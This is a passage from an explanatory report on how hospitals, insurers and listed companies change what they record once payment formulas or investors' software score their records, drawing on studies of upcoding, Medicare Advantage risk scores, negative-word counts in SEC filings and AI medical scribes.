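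In 2009, France expanded its classification of hospital stays from about 800 groups to 2,200, mainly by adding four levels of severity. The country's statistics agency also ran the stays from before 2009 through the new software, so earlier and later years could still be compared. Milcent (2019), in *From downcoding to upcoding*, could therefore apply one fixed rule to 145 million stays from 2006 to 2011 and look only at changes in what hospitals had recorded.

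After the 2009 reform, the probability that a stay fell into the lowest severity level dropped by about 2.1% beyond the existing trend. For-profit hospitals responded most, and public hospitals without a research role responded least. The new severity levels depended on diagnoses, not procedures, so a hospital could not reach a higher level by operating more. Severity was already rising before the reform, and there was no unaffected group of hospitals for comparison, so the estimate depends on the earlier trend having otherwise continued. As Milcent's title suggests, some of the shift may have corrected earlier undercoding, since hospitals had less reason to list secondary diagnoses when fewer of them affected payment.

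The French budget is fixed, so extra codes at one hospital reduce what others are paid. Suppose two hospitals each report 100 points of activity and share €200 million, so that each point is worth €1 million. If one reaches 110 points by adding codes, the total rises to 210 and each point is worth about €952,000. The first hospital then receives about €104.8 million and the second about €95.2 million, although neither has changed how it treats patients. Milcent found a transfer of this kind from public non-research hospitals to for-profit ones. Because a hospital can lose money by leaving its records as they were, even those that would rather not add codes are under pressure to do so.

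Indonesia's government tried to prevent the problem by reducing the extra payment for severe codes. Between 2015 and 2017, the average ratio of the highest price to the lowest within a diagnosis-related group (DRG) fell by nearly 30%. The share of stays coded at the highest severity fell from 6.05% to 5.46%. The price change accounted for about two fifths of that drop, a small effect for such a large cut. Every hospital in the insurance scheme faced new prices, so there was no comparison group with unchanged prices.

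Hospitals therefore appear to change their coding in response to price, but the response varies. It seems to depend on who owns the hospital and how long the hospital has had to learn the system. The studies also measure different outcomes, so their figures cannot be used to rank countries by honesty.

### The growth of top-severity codes

In 2007, Medicare replaced its paired groups with the system in the diabetes example, which has up to three levels of severity. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, studied what happened next in Florida, Kentucky, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Their data covered nearly 38 million stays at 553 hospitals and included patients with private insurance as well as Medicare.

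Hospital stays at the highest severity level rose from 17.2 per 1,000 residents in 2011 to 24.2 in 2019, a 41% increase. The average stay remained at about 4.9 days. To find out how much of the rise reflected sicker patients, Crespin and colleagues estimated how hospitals would have coded the later patients if coding practice had not changed.

For each base group, they fitted a statistical model to the 2011 stays to estimate the chance of a top-severity code from the patient's age, sex, race, insurer, existing illnesses and length of stay, and from the hospital. They then applied the model to later patients. If an 80-year-old with a six-day stay and a given set of illnesses had a 30% chance of a top-severity code in 2011, a similar patient in 2015 counted as 0.3 of a top-severity stay. Adding up these chances gave the number of top-severity stays expected under the old coding habits.

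The United States adopted a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so data from before and after the change were not directly comparable. The researchers therefore fitted a second model to 2016 data and assumed that coding intensity had stayed constant between 2015 and 2016. The final prediction for 2019 was 19.4 top-severity stays per 1,000 residents, a rise of 13%. The actual increase was 7.0 per 1,000, of which the model explains 2.2. The remaining 4.8, or roughly two thirds, is unexplained.

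Crespin and colleagues call the unexplained part "upcoding", by which they mean any systematic move towards higher severity, whether or not the codes are accurate. They describe their estimate as an upper bound because they had no laboratory results or doctors' notes, and patients may have become sicker in ways that billing data do not capture. Better technology could also have let hospitals treat equally complicated patients in fewer days, but allowing for differences in hospital technology and quality barely changed the result.

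The error could also run in the opposite direction, because the measure of existing illnesses comes from diagnosis codes too. It rose by 14% between 2011 and 2015 and by another 19% between 2016 and 2019. If hospitals were recording old illnesses more thoroughly, the model would have overestimated how sick patients were, and some of the predicted 13% would also reflect a change in recording. The assumption that coding did not change between 2015 and 2016 could also hide some growth. The true value could therefore exceed the stated "upper bound".

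Heart failure contributed more of the additional top-severity stays than any other base group. By 2019, 27% of its discharges had a top-severity code that the model did not explain. The code for a sudden worsening of chronic heart failure in which the heart does not relax properly rose from 2.7% of these discharges in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. The disease itself is unlikely to have changed so much in three years. But a doctor who used to write "heart failure" and now specifies the type may be giving the next doctor useful information.

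The extra top-severity codes were associated with $14.6 billion in additional hospital payments in 2019, including $5.8 billion from private insurers and $4.6 billion from Medicare. The unexplained share of stays was larger for Medicare patients (7.6%) than for privately insured patients (5.5%), even though private insurers paid about 2.4 times Medicare's prices, which would suggest a stronger response for their patients. Some private insurers do not pay by DRG, which may explain the difference. Hospitals may also apply one coding policy to all patients and find more conditions in older ones.

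### Electronic records and the cost of a complete claim

A claim can omit a true diagnosis because documenting it takes work. Gowrisankaran and colleagues cite research that found hospitals sometimes submitted a vague code for heart failure even though any specific code would have paid more. If such omissions are common, anything that makes coding easier could raise payments without any false claims. Electronic medical records make coding easier, and AI tools that draft notes and suggest codes may reduce the work further.

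Medicare's 2007 reform made it possible to test the idea because it changed both the reward for a high code and the work needed to justify one. Of admissions in 2006, 77.7% had a qualifying complication under the old list, but only 40.3% would have had one under the new lists. Although the number of listed conditions grew from 3,326 to 4,922, the conditions were much narrower. Before the reform, a chronic disease was often enough to qualify. Afterward, the record usually had to show a new acute illness or a sudden worsening of an existing disease.

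The two explanations predict different patterns. If hospitals inflate records for money, high codes should increase most in the base groups where the extra payment for them increased most, and electronic records should strengthen that response. If hospitals use too few high codes because documenting them takes work, high codes should increase where electronic records save the most work. Software can turn a doctor's notes into codes only if the notes mention the condition. Doctors who treat illnesses without surgery usually describe them in detail, while surgeons are trained to describe the operation. Electronic records should therefore help more with non-surgical patients.

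The later version of the study, *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (2019), found what the second explanation predicts. Immediately after the reform, hospitals with electronic records reported 1.25 percentage points more high-paying codes, with the increase only among non-surgical admissions. Money had some effect before the reform, when each additional unit of DRG weight in the extra payment was associated with 0.63 percentage points more high-paying codes. For the gap of 0.42 in the diabetes example, that would be about a quarter of a percentage point. After the reform, larger extra payments were no longer associated with more high-paying codes.

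This result differs from Dafny's, possibly because hospitals faced much heavier penalties for fraud by 2007 than in 1988. It is also evidence against the view that hospitals simply used new software to chase payments. However, it doesn't prove that the additional codes were accurate. When doctors can add a diagnosis with one click, they can more easily add outdated or doubtful codes as well as true ones. Those questionable codes would also appear mostly among non-surgical patients.

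Research on Medicare payment errors by Jianjing Lin and Keith Joiner, two of the same researchers, provides a more direct check and supports the more favourable reading. UMass Amherst reports that underpayments were on average 11.7% lower at hospitals with advanced electronic records than at those without, and that overpayments were no higher. If the software had mainly produced unsupported codes, overpayments should have been higher.

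Payment reviews of this kind usually compare the claim with patient notes written by the hospital's own staff. They can catch a code that the notes don't support, but they are less likely to catch a note that overstates the illness. Omissions can fall while a code is applied more loosely, as the blood tests in the Boston study showed for kidney failure. Electronic records may well have had both effects across the country.

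### Readmission rates and longer lists of diagnoses

Diagnosis codes also affect how well a hospital appears to perform. Since 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The expected rate depends on how ill the patients were, which Medicare judges partly from the diagnoses on their claims.

Recording more diagnoses can therefore improve the result without preventing any returns. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 100 patients come back and that the formula predicted 20, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the hospital lists more of each patient's illnesses and the formula now predicts 22, the ratio falls to 0.91, even though the same 20 patients came back.

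Official figures showed readmissions falling after Congress created the programme in 2010, and many people credited the penalties. At about the same time, a new standard for electronic claims gave hospitals room to list more diagnoses, which made patients look sicker. When Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) accounted for this change in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, about half of the apparent decline in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions disappeared. Many of the added diagnoses may already have been in the hospitals' own notes, with no space for them on the claim, so the extra codes could be accurate and still lead to a false conclusion about the policy.

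*Hospitals Excel at 'Learning for the Test'*, a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health, describes a related analysis in which the number of reported codes and the coded severity of patients both rose by roughly 50% between 2008 and 2015. The increase was greater at large hospitals, as the models predict for writers with more resources. Yet the hospitals' data became no better at predicting which patients would have an unplanned admission, as it should have if the new codes had separated sicker patients from healthier ones. This is only indirect evidence of inflation, because many patients return for reasons that no diagnosis code records, such as having nobody at home to help them.

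### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

About 55% of eligible Medicare beneficiaries now choose a private insurance plan through Medicare Advantage. Medicare pays the plan a fixed amount for each member and adjusts it with a *risk score*, which software calculates largely from the member's recorded diagnoses. If a score of 1.0 brings in $12,000 a year, a score of 1.2 brings in $14,400. The adjustment is meant to stop plans from avoiding sick people, but it also pays them to find and record illness.

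The formula's weights come from traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly and a doctor's payment usually does not depend on how many diagnoses the patient has. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* explains that using these weights to pay private plans makes their payments too high on average, even if every code they submit is accurate.

In an invented example, traditional Medicare covers 100 people. Eighty are healthy and cost $10,000 a year each, and 20 have a heart condition and cost $20,000 each. Doctors record the condition in only 10 of the 20. The payment formula correctly sets the price for a person with the code at $20,000. But the 90 people without the code include 10 unrecorded heart patients, so the formula sets their price at the group's average cost of $11,111. A private plan then enrols 100 people with the same health and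 costs, and records all 20 heart conditions. It receives $20,000 for each of the 20 and $11,111 for each of the other 80, or about $1.289 million in total, while their care costs $1.2 million. The plan recorded its patients' conditions honestly but is overpaid by 7%, because the price for people without the code includes the cost of cases that doctors in traditional Medicare failed to record.

The real difference is hard to measure because people choose their plans, and those who choose private ones may be healthier or sicker to begin with. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, therefore tracked the average score of whole counties as private enrolment grew. A county's average would stay the same if people switched systems and kept their scores, but it would rise if private plans recorded more diagnoses for the same people. The average did rise with private enrolment, and they estimated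 that private plans produced scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, publishes its own estimate every year. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that scores in private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects that the gap will fall to about 10% in 2026, mainly because Medicare has finished introducing a new formula designed to be less sensitive to coding differences. The law also requires a cut of at least 5.9% to all private plans' scores. After that cut, scores remain about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04), which MedPAC expects to account for $22 billion of the $615 billion in payments.

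A uniform cut corrects for average coding intensity but not for differences between insurers. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded less intensively than the cut assumes, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level. The first group loses more from the cut than it gained from coding, while the second can use its surplus to offer better benefits and attract more members. This is the problem of unequal gaming ability described in the theoretical models.

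MedPAC attributes the higher scores to several causes, including more thorough documentation and fraudulent data, and says the available data are often not enough to separate them. How insurers find the diagnoses gives some indication of the cause. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation, cites a MedPAC finding that about half of the difference comes from chart reviews and health risk assessments. In a chart review, the insurer searches existing medical records for diagnoses that support a payment. A health risk assessment is a survey or visit to collect information about a member's health. Both can find real illnesses that a busy doctor did not record. But a diagnosis that appears nowhere else on a patient's claims may not have affected the patient's care.

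Sources disagree about the size of the problem. In a letter to the government, Brookings (2026), a think tank, says there is abundant evidence that private plans report more conditions than would be recorded for the same people in traditional Medicare. In *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) argues that MedPAC greatly overstates the gap. Buck cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, who put the difference at 1.5% to 2%. If that figure describes scores before the 5.9% cut, Medicare already takes back more than the extra coding brings in. If it describes scores after the cut, it is about two percentage points below MedPAC's estimate, a difference worth roughly half of the $22 billion.

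## Company filings after investors began reading them by software

Many investors now run company reports through software that scores the prose, and since 2011 managers have been able to look up which words count against them under a widely used scoring rule. Companies still have much more freedom than hospital coders, who choose from a fixed set of codes whose payments the government publishes. Large parts of company reports are prose, and nobody publishes a payment for each word.

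### Counting negative words

Companies traded on American stock exchanges must send an annual report (a 10-K) and quarterly reports (10-Qs) to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The SEC posts them on EDGAR, a free public database. A simple program can measure a report's tone by comparing every word with a list of negative words:

score = 100 × negative words / all words

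The result depends on which word list is used. Researchers and investors long relied on the Harvard psychological dictionary, which covers general English and counts "liability" as negative, though in accounting the word means money owed. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that almost three quarters of the Harvard list's negative words are not usually negative in finance, and in 2011 they published word lists made for financial reports. According to Cao and colleagues, these became the leading lists for software that scores financial text.

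In the invented sentence "Sales declined after the closure of two plants, which left the company with a new liability," the Harvard list flags "liability", while the finance list flags "declined" and "closure", 2 of the 16 words, for a score of 12.5 percent. A manager who knows the finance list could write, "We sold $40 million of goods, compared with $46 million last year, now run eight plants instead of ten, and owe a further $2 million." That version scores zero and gives a human reader more information. Deleting the sentence would also bring the score to zero, so a falling count of flagged words can't show whether companies are rephrasing bad news or leaving it out.

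Researchers can compare filings from before and after 2011, when the new word lists changed the scoring rule. If companies write for the software, words on the new negative list should become rarer after 2011, especially at companies whose filings many machines read. The Harvard list, which did not change that year, serves as a placebo. The 2011 date is slightly imprecise because Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009, but only 10 other works cited it before 2011, compared with 243 by 2013.

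### Which filings machines read

Cao and colleagues found that machine downloads of companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. They studied 359,819 reports that 13,763 companies filed between 2003 and 2016, and counted downloads in the first seven days after each filing appeared. EDGAR's logs record the internet address behind each download. The researchers classed an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 different companies in one day, and they also counted web crawlers identified in the logs as machines.

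A company writing a report cannot know how many machines will download it, but it can look at past downloads. The researchers therefore estimated each filing's machine readership from downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters. The SEC released the logs about six months late, so they also tried figures a year older and got similar results.

A download does not prove that the filing was read, and it is hard to tell who made most of the downloads. Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds known for trading by computer, top the researchers' list of investors. But the 20 largest investors the researchers could identify made only about 2.5 million machine downloads between 2004 and 2016, a small fraction of the total for 2016 alone. Some of the rest may have come from data vendors that sell to investors, and some from people with no money at stake.

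Two other measures partly address this. The first is the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs. The second is the supply of information technology graduates in the states where its investors have their headquarters. Most investors chose their headquarters before AI mattered to them, and surely for reasons unrelated to how a company formats its reports, so the second measure is less likely to reflect a hidden factor that also affects the company's writing.

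### Formats that software can read

Cao and colleagues first looked for changes in format. They scored each filing on how easily a program could separate tables from text, extract numbers and identify what each table cell contained. The score also reflected whether the filing was self-contained and used standard characters.

Cao and colleagues compare two annual reports that differ in how easily software can read them. The report that the restaurant chain Applebee's filed in 2005 has no tags marking where the first table begins and ends, and its text refers to more than ten separate documents. The report that the Bank of Hawaii filed in 2012 has tags for each table, row and cell. The two look much alike in a web browser, but a program can extract the bank's figures far more easily.

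When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, or roughly six times as many, machine readability was 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads, presumably mostly by people, showed no such link. The SEC began requiring software-readable tags in financial statements between 2009 and 2011, but average machine readability rose most steeply up to 2008, so companies made much of the change before they had to.

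These formats mainly help investors who own the software. After filings with one standard deviation more machine downloads, the first profitable trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner, and the speedup was larger when the filing was easier for machines to read. The gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell the stock also widened by an extra 0.14 percentage points, about 19% of the median gap. Dealers tend to widen this gap when they fear the other side knows more. Investors without the software may therefore pay more to trade in the minutes after a filing, even if nothing in the filing is misleading.

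### Fewer listed words after 2011

The average filing contains 1.63 negative words per 100, as measured by the finance list. After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an additional fall of 0.09 to 0.11 negative words per 100. In a 30,000-word filing with about 490 negative words, that is 27 to 33 fewer. There was no such fall for negative words on the Harvard list.

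Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words that suggest litigation, uncertainty, weak confidence or strong confidence. They found that stock prices responded less favorably to reports with more words from the negative, uncertainty, weak confidence or strong confidence lists. The table shows Cao and colleagues' estimates for all of these lists as numbers of words in a 30,000-word filing. Where it gives a range, one figure comes from comparing companies within an industry and the other from following the same company over time.

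| Type of word | Average number | Additional change after 2011 with six times as many machine downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, finance list | 490 | 27 to 33 fewer |
| Negative, Harvard list | 1,210 | 5 to 15 more |
| Litigation, such as "claimant" | 290 | 30 fewer |
| Uncertainty, such as "contingency" | 430 | 8 to 11 fewer |
| Weak confidence, such as "could" | 156 | 15 to 18 fewer |
| Strong confidence, such as "must" | 89 | 4 fewer |

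The increase in Harvard words is statistically clear only when the researchers compare each company's filings over time. They suggest that managers replaced words on the finance list with synonyms from the older Harvard list. Another possibility is that managers stopped worrying about the Harvard list once investors' software stopped using it.

A sixfold difference in machine downloads is very large, because most of the variation in the data comes from the growth of downloads over the years. The analysis removes that growth by comparing filings from the same year. The year and the companies' characteristics together explain 92% to 94% of the variation, and after accounting for them, downloads typically differ between similar companies by a factor of about 1.5. By the same estimates, a difference of that size would mean about 6 to 9 fewer negative words in a 30,000-word filing, a change that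 few human readers would notice.

Among the words on the finance list but not the Harvard list, the researchers also looked for those that companies dropped most. Between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016, the largest percentage falls were for "restatement" (a correction of accounts already published), "declined", "misstatement", "closure" and "late", followed by "dismissed", "inquiry", "alleged", "omitted" and "restructuring". These words became 10% to 35% less common. In absolute terms "restructuring" fell most, but even the largest falls were only 0.15 to 0.35 uses per filing. These figures cover all companies, whether or not many machines read their reports.

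As the models of strategic writers predict, companies responded more strongly where they had more to gain and less strongly where their wording could do them more harm. Companies with a large increase in outside financing cut listed words by about a third more than others, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. The reduction was about 40% smaller in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. A company that plays down a problem gives shareholders grounds to sue if the problem gets worse.

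### Did companies have less bad news?

All companies used fewer negative words over the period, but those with the most and the fewest machine downloads followed similar trends until 2011 and then diverged. This is consistent with the new list causing the divergence, but something else may have happened to these companies at about the same time.

The recovery from the financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation. Companies had less bad news to report after 2011, and those with many machine downloads, which tend to be large and heavily traded, may have recovered faster than others.

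Cao and colleagues tested this by controlling for bankruptcies, forced departures of chief executives, and accounting misstatements that led to SEC enforcement, and the estimate barely changed. That is reassuring about those three events, but they are rare and extreme. The test does not control for restructurings, plant closures or ordinary lawsuits, and several of the words that companies dropped most refer to these.

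The Harvard placebo is good evidence against a general change in style but weaker evidence against a change in events. Most of the Harvard list's negative words are not bad news in a financial report, so a company whose business improved might use fewer finance-list words and about as many Harvard words as before. An external check would be to compare companies that had, say, closed the same number of plants, and see whether those with more machine readers described the closures differently.

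The negative-word score became less useful for predicting stock returns after 2011. Companies may have learned to manage the score, but signals of this kind also often lose their value once researchers publish them, because investors trade on them until the profit disappears. The decline therefore doesn't show how much information the wording has lost.

### Voices and newer language software

Some executives adjust their words for software. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment company Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up, and described a "game of cat and mouse" between executives and machines. Cao and colleagues therefore extended their study to speech. They used software to rate vocal emotion in recordings of 43,462 conference calls from 2010 to 2016, in which managers discussed results with analysts and investors.

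At companies with one standard deviation more machine downloads, managers' voices scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on positivity, while the difference in excitement was much smaller. The results changed little after accounting for whether profits had beaten analysts' forecasts. This evidence is weaker than the word counts because no new scoring rule for voices appeared on a known date, and the researchers had to use downloads of written reports to estimate how many machines were analysing the voices. Managers of companies that attract computerised investors may also just be better trained speakers.

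The SEC stopped publishing its download logs after June 2017, so the main measure covers none of the period in which language models became common. The version Cao and colleagues published in 2023 adds a test based on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT uses word order and context, so it can recognise a negative sentence that contains no listed word. The researchers used it to count negative sentences in the part of the annual report where managers discuss the year's results. After 2018, the share of negative sentences fell more at companies with more AI-equipped investors.

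This second event makes it less likely that the 2011 result was a coincidence, but the test is limited. It covers only one year of reports from after the change, because it leaves out filings from 2018 and the data end in 2019. The researchers measured tone with a version of BERT adapted to financial text. Its developers described it in 2020, so companies writing in 2019 could not have checked their drafts against it. They may have used similar tools, or learned from human advisers to avoid negative sentences.

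A language model is not necessarily harder to write for than software that uses a word list, even though writers have no list to consult. A company can ask a language model how negative a draft sounds and revise the draft until the model rates it less negative. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that investor relations departments were already testing drafts with algorithms.

Keren Bar-Hava, a professor at the Hebrew University, argued in a 2025 Wall Street Journal opinion article that companies now write their reports for AI. According to a summary in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' legal liability, the argument rests on 108 reports from 27 large American companies between 2021 and 2024. The reports' tone became more positive even when results got worse, words such as "might" and "could" became less common, and some of the most positive reports came from the weakest companies.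 The sample is small and has no comparison group, and the figures don't link the change to AI. Weak companies already had reasons to sound cheerful when only people read their reports.

*More Than Human*, a study of conference calls from 2015 to 2024, gives a more favorable picture of AI-written language. It used language models to estimate how much of the managers' text was AI-generated. That text was more positive and more sophisticated than the rest, but it didn't appear to help managers mislead investors. The study found that managers with stronger reasons to mislead relied less on AI. Calls with more AI-written language were also associated with larger stock price responses to the results and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts.

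The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent. This fits the possibility, raised by the models of muddled scores, that a tool that mainly helps weak writers can make records both more positive and more informative. However, the study examines AI as a writer and doesn't test whether managers were trying to get a favorable reading from AI. Its results also depend on how well software can tell AI-written language from remarks prepared by a good human speechwriter.

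### Forecasts that companies stop giving

Companies can withhold some information as well as choose their words. They must publish their accounts, but forecasts of future sales or profits are voluntary. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examines whether AI readers give companies more reason to withhold these forecasts.

In a standard model of disclosure, investors who are sure that a manager knows what the company is worth assume that a silent manager is hiding bad news. The best of the silent companies therefore gains by disclosing, which makes the remaining silent ones look worse, and this repeats until nearly every company discloses.

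The study adds an AI reader that sometimes makes up figures. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only its manager knows it. The manager can publish the true figure or stay silent. The investor is equally likely to rely on a careful person, who always notices silence, or on an AI system. The system reports a published figure correctly but invents one at random if the manager stays silent, and the investor cannot tell a published figure from an invented one.

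Under these assumptions, the study's formulas imply that companies worth less than about 29 stay silent. The table shows the average price investors would pay for a company worth 25.

| Manager's choice | Price if a person reads | Average price if AI reads | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the figure | 25.0 | 14.6 | 19.8 |
| Stay silent | 14.6 | 39.6 | 27.1 |

A person who finds no figure in a filing infers that the company is worth less than 29, and the investor pays 14.6, the average value of the silent companies. The AI system would instead invent a figure, which would usually be above 29 and look real. Investors know this and discount every figure the system reports, but a silent company still does better than it deserves. When the reader is an AI system, a company worth 25 does not benefit from publishing its true value, because investors expect a company worth that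 little to stay silent and assume the system invented the figure.

Every company in this example except the worst would publish if all its readers were careful humans. If readers were an even mix of humans and AI, 29% of companies would stay silent, and if all readers were AI, half would. The discount on reported figures also hurts honest companies. An honest company worth 30 would still publish, but investors relying on AI would pay only about 25.5 for it.

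The study tested the key assumption on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The researchers asked it 100 times about each of 100 companies' profit forecasts for 2020. When a company had published no forecast, 61.5% of the answers still contained one. When a company had published one, 23.3% of the answers left it out, so AI readers also miss published information, contrary to the simple version of the theory. The model had no search tool in this test. Systems that look up the filing should invent fewer forecasts, and the theory predicts that more companies will then disclose.

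The study tested whether companies had begun disclosing less, using data on 1,252 American companies from the start of 2021 to the end of 2023. It compared companies covered by at least one analyst with a technical background with those covered only by other analysts, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the chance that a company in the first group issued any forecast in a given quarter fell, relative to the second group, by 19.8% of the sample average. The equivalent fall for profit forecasts was 37.0%. The two groups had followed similar trends in the seven quarters before the launch.

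The study's weak point is its measure of AI reading. It did not observe which analysts used ChatGPT, but assumed that those with technical skills or degrees were more likely to use it. In the survey it cited as support, 46% of workers with science and technology degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 40% of workers with degrees in business, economics or communication, who resemble the other analysts. The average company in the sample had about 11 analysts. At those rates, 11 technical graduates would include 5.1 AI users, and 11 business graduates would include 4.4. Analysts with specific AI skills may differ more than this, but it would be surprising if such a small gap in readership cut forecasts by a fifth.

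Technical analysts may also cover different kinds of companies. ChatGPT's launch made the future of many technology businesses harder to predict, which gave managers who no longer trusted their forecasts a good reason not to publish them. The study acknowledges that changes in business risk could affect the result. Some of its other findings fit the theory. Analysts responded less to the forecasts that companies with technical analysts still gave, and forecasts fell more at companies with foreign operations, where the study expects AI systems to make more mistakes. This last difference was much weaker when the study measured complexity by the number of regions in which a company operates.

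Companies may still disclose information when intermediaries make errors. *Disclosure under noisy information processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models investors who learn about companies through imperfect sources such as analysts, auditors and data providers. In the model, if disclosure costs little, any amount of noise in these sources leads every company to disclose. If it costs more, there are two possible outcomes, with different amounts of disclosure. Whether AI readers lead companies to disclose more or less thus depends on the kind of mistakes the systems make and the cost of disclosure, both of which may change from one generation of software to the next.

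### Figures that software can cross-check

Software may have the opposite effect on the accounts themselves, where a false statement is easier to detect than a rosy phrase. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2023) that machine readers leave managers less room to manipulate figures.

Older methods for detecting false accounts combine a few figures in a simple formula, so a manager who inflates sales can adjust the other figures until the result looks normal. Machine learning can also examine how figures relate to one another. For example, sales that grow much faster than the number of employees may look suspicious even if each figure seems reasonable alone. Just 20 figures form 190 pairs, so making all the relationships look right takes far more work than changing one number.

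Cao, Liang and Moon measured the share of each annual report's downloads that came from machines, and compared it with a machine learning model's estimate of the risk of a later restatement. An increase of one standard deviation in machine readership was associated with a 10% lower estimated risk and a 31% lower chance that the model would class the company as high risk. They found no clear relationship between machine readership and older measures of manipulation. The link with estimated restatement risk was stronger for companies with complicated accounts, where software has the greatest advantage.

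Companies with honest accounts might attract more machine readers because their reports are easier to process. To account for this, the researchers used the supply of technology graduates near investors' headquarters, as in the study of wording, and reached the same conclusion. They also found that estimated risk fell at retailers after satellite images of their sites became available to investors. These images are a fully external check because a manager can edit the sales figure but not the number of cars in the car park.

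A lower risk score could still mean that managers had learned to produce accounts that software rates as normal, which would be the same kind of change in recording as avoiding listed words. Cao, Liang and Moon therefore also counted actual misstatements and found fewer where machine readership was higher. This is better evidence of honest accounts than the risk score, but the count includes only misstatements that somebody discovered.

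## Medical notes and billing codes written with AI

American doctors and hospitals increasingly use AI to write the records that insurers' software reads. These tools make it easier to add both true and doubtful entries. Medical bills have shifted towards more expensive codes since the tools began to spread. Researchers have found it much harder to show that the tools caused this shift, or that the extra entries are false.

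### From a conversation to a claim

An AI *scribe* records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts a note, which the doctor has to check and sign. A human coder turns the signed note into codes for diagnoses and services, which go to the insurer on a claim. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes this process in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026). The briefing reports that many coders already use software that suggests codes, and that newer systems can assign codes without a human. It also cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

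Tools that search charts for billable diagnoses go through the patient's whole record, including laboratory results and earlier notes, whereas scribes start from what people said during one visit. If a blood test shows low haemoglobin and no doctor has mentioned it, a search tool can suggest a diagnosis of anaemia. Scribes mainly affect payment for office visits, but search tools matter most for hospital stays, where one extra diagnosis can move the patient into a better-paid diagnosis-related group (DRG).

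An AI scribe gives a hospital's search tool more text to search, and vendors have begun to combine the two. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, launched a tool in September 2026 that checks hospital claims against recorded bedside conversations before the hospital sends the bill (Pennic, *Abridge Enters the Mid-Revenue Cycle with Pre-Bill AI*, 2026).

Payment for an office visit depends largely on its *level*. There are five levels for established patients (those the practice has seen recently) and four for new ones. Since 2021, doctors have set the level by either the total time they spent on the visit that day or the complexity of their decisions. Suppose a doctor renews the prescriptions of an established patient whose high blood pressure and diabetes are both under control. If the note covers only the blood pressure, the visit usually counts as level 3. If it covers both conditions, the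 visit counts as level 4, which pays up to about $40 more. When an AI scribe includes the diabetes in the note, the higher payment is justified if the doctor did manage it. But the payment rises by the same amount if the patient only mentioned diabetes in passing and the scribe's draft presents it as a condition the doctor managed.

### Billing after doctors start using scribes

In the best-designed study of adoption, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, analysed nearly 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025, and compared the 698 who took up an AI scribe with the 867 who did not. They measured billed work in *relative value units*, the points Medicare uses to price doctors' services. Physicians with scribes billed 1.81 more units a week than the others, an increase of 5.8%, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates.

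About half of the 5.8% increase in billed work came from extra visits. Visits rose by 2.8%, so billed work per visit rose by about 2.9% (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.029). The per-visit increase came from more services in each visit or higher codes for the same services, and the study can't separate these. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have been planning to take on more work anyway.

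Insurers did not reject a larger share of the scribe users' claims, which suggests that the notes met insurers' documentation rules. The notes could still have been inaccurate, because insurers usually check a claim against the note it was based on.

McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, tested an AI scribe for 90 days from October 2024. In *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, Frost, Collier and colleagues compared the billing of 23 clinicians before and after they started using it. The share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 60.9% to 64.7%, while the share billed at level 5, the highest, hardly changed. That amounts to about nine more level 4 visits per clinician per month. They estimated that the higher codes were worth $379 per clinician per month. An 8.5% rise in the number of visits brought the projected gain to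 $2,629, so the higher codes accounted for only about 14%.

The projected gain would exceed $31,000 a year, ten times the UCSF figure. McLeod may have chosen clinicians who stood to gain more, since it limited the pilot to those already efficient at documentation and analysed only those who used the scribe for more than a fifth of their visits. But a gap this large is also a good reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons. The pilot had no control group, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the season may have affected the results.

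Hospitals may choose an AI scribe for more than the quality of its notes, as McLeod did. In a blind comparison, a panel of 25 staff members ranked the chosen product's notes second. Physicians and technical reviewers later preferred it because it had more functions, including voice-guided help with billing and coding.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers a longer period but also has no comparison group. It examines six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits coded at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

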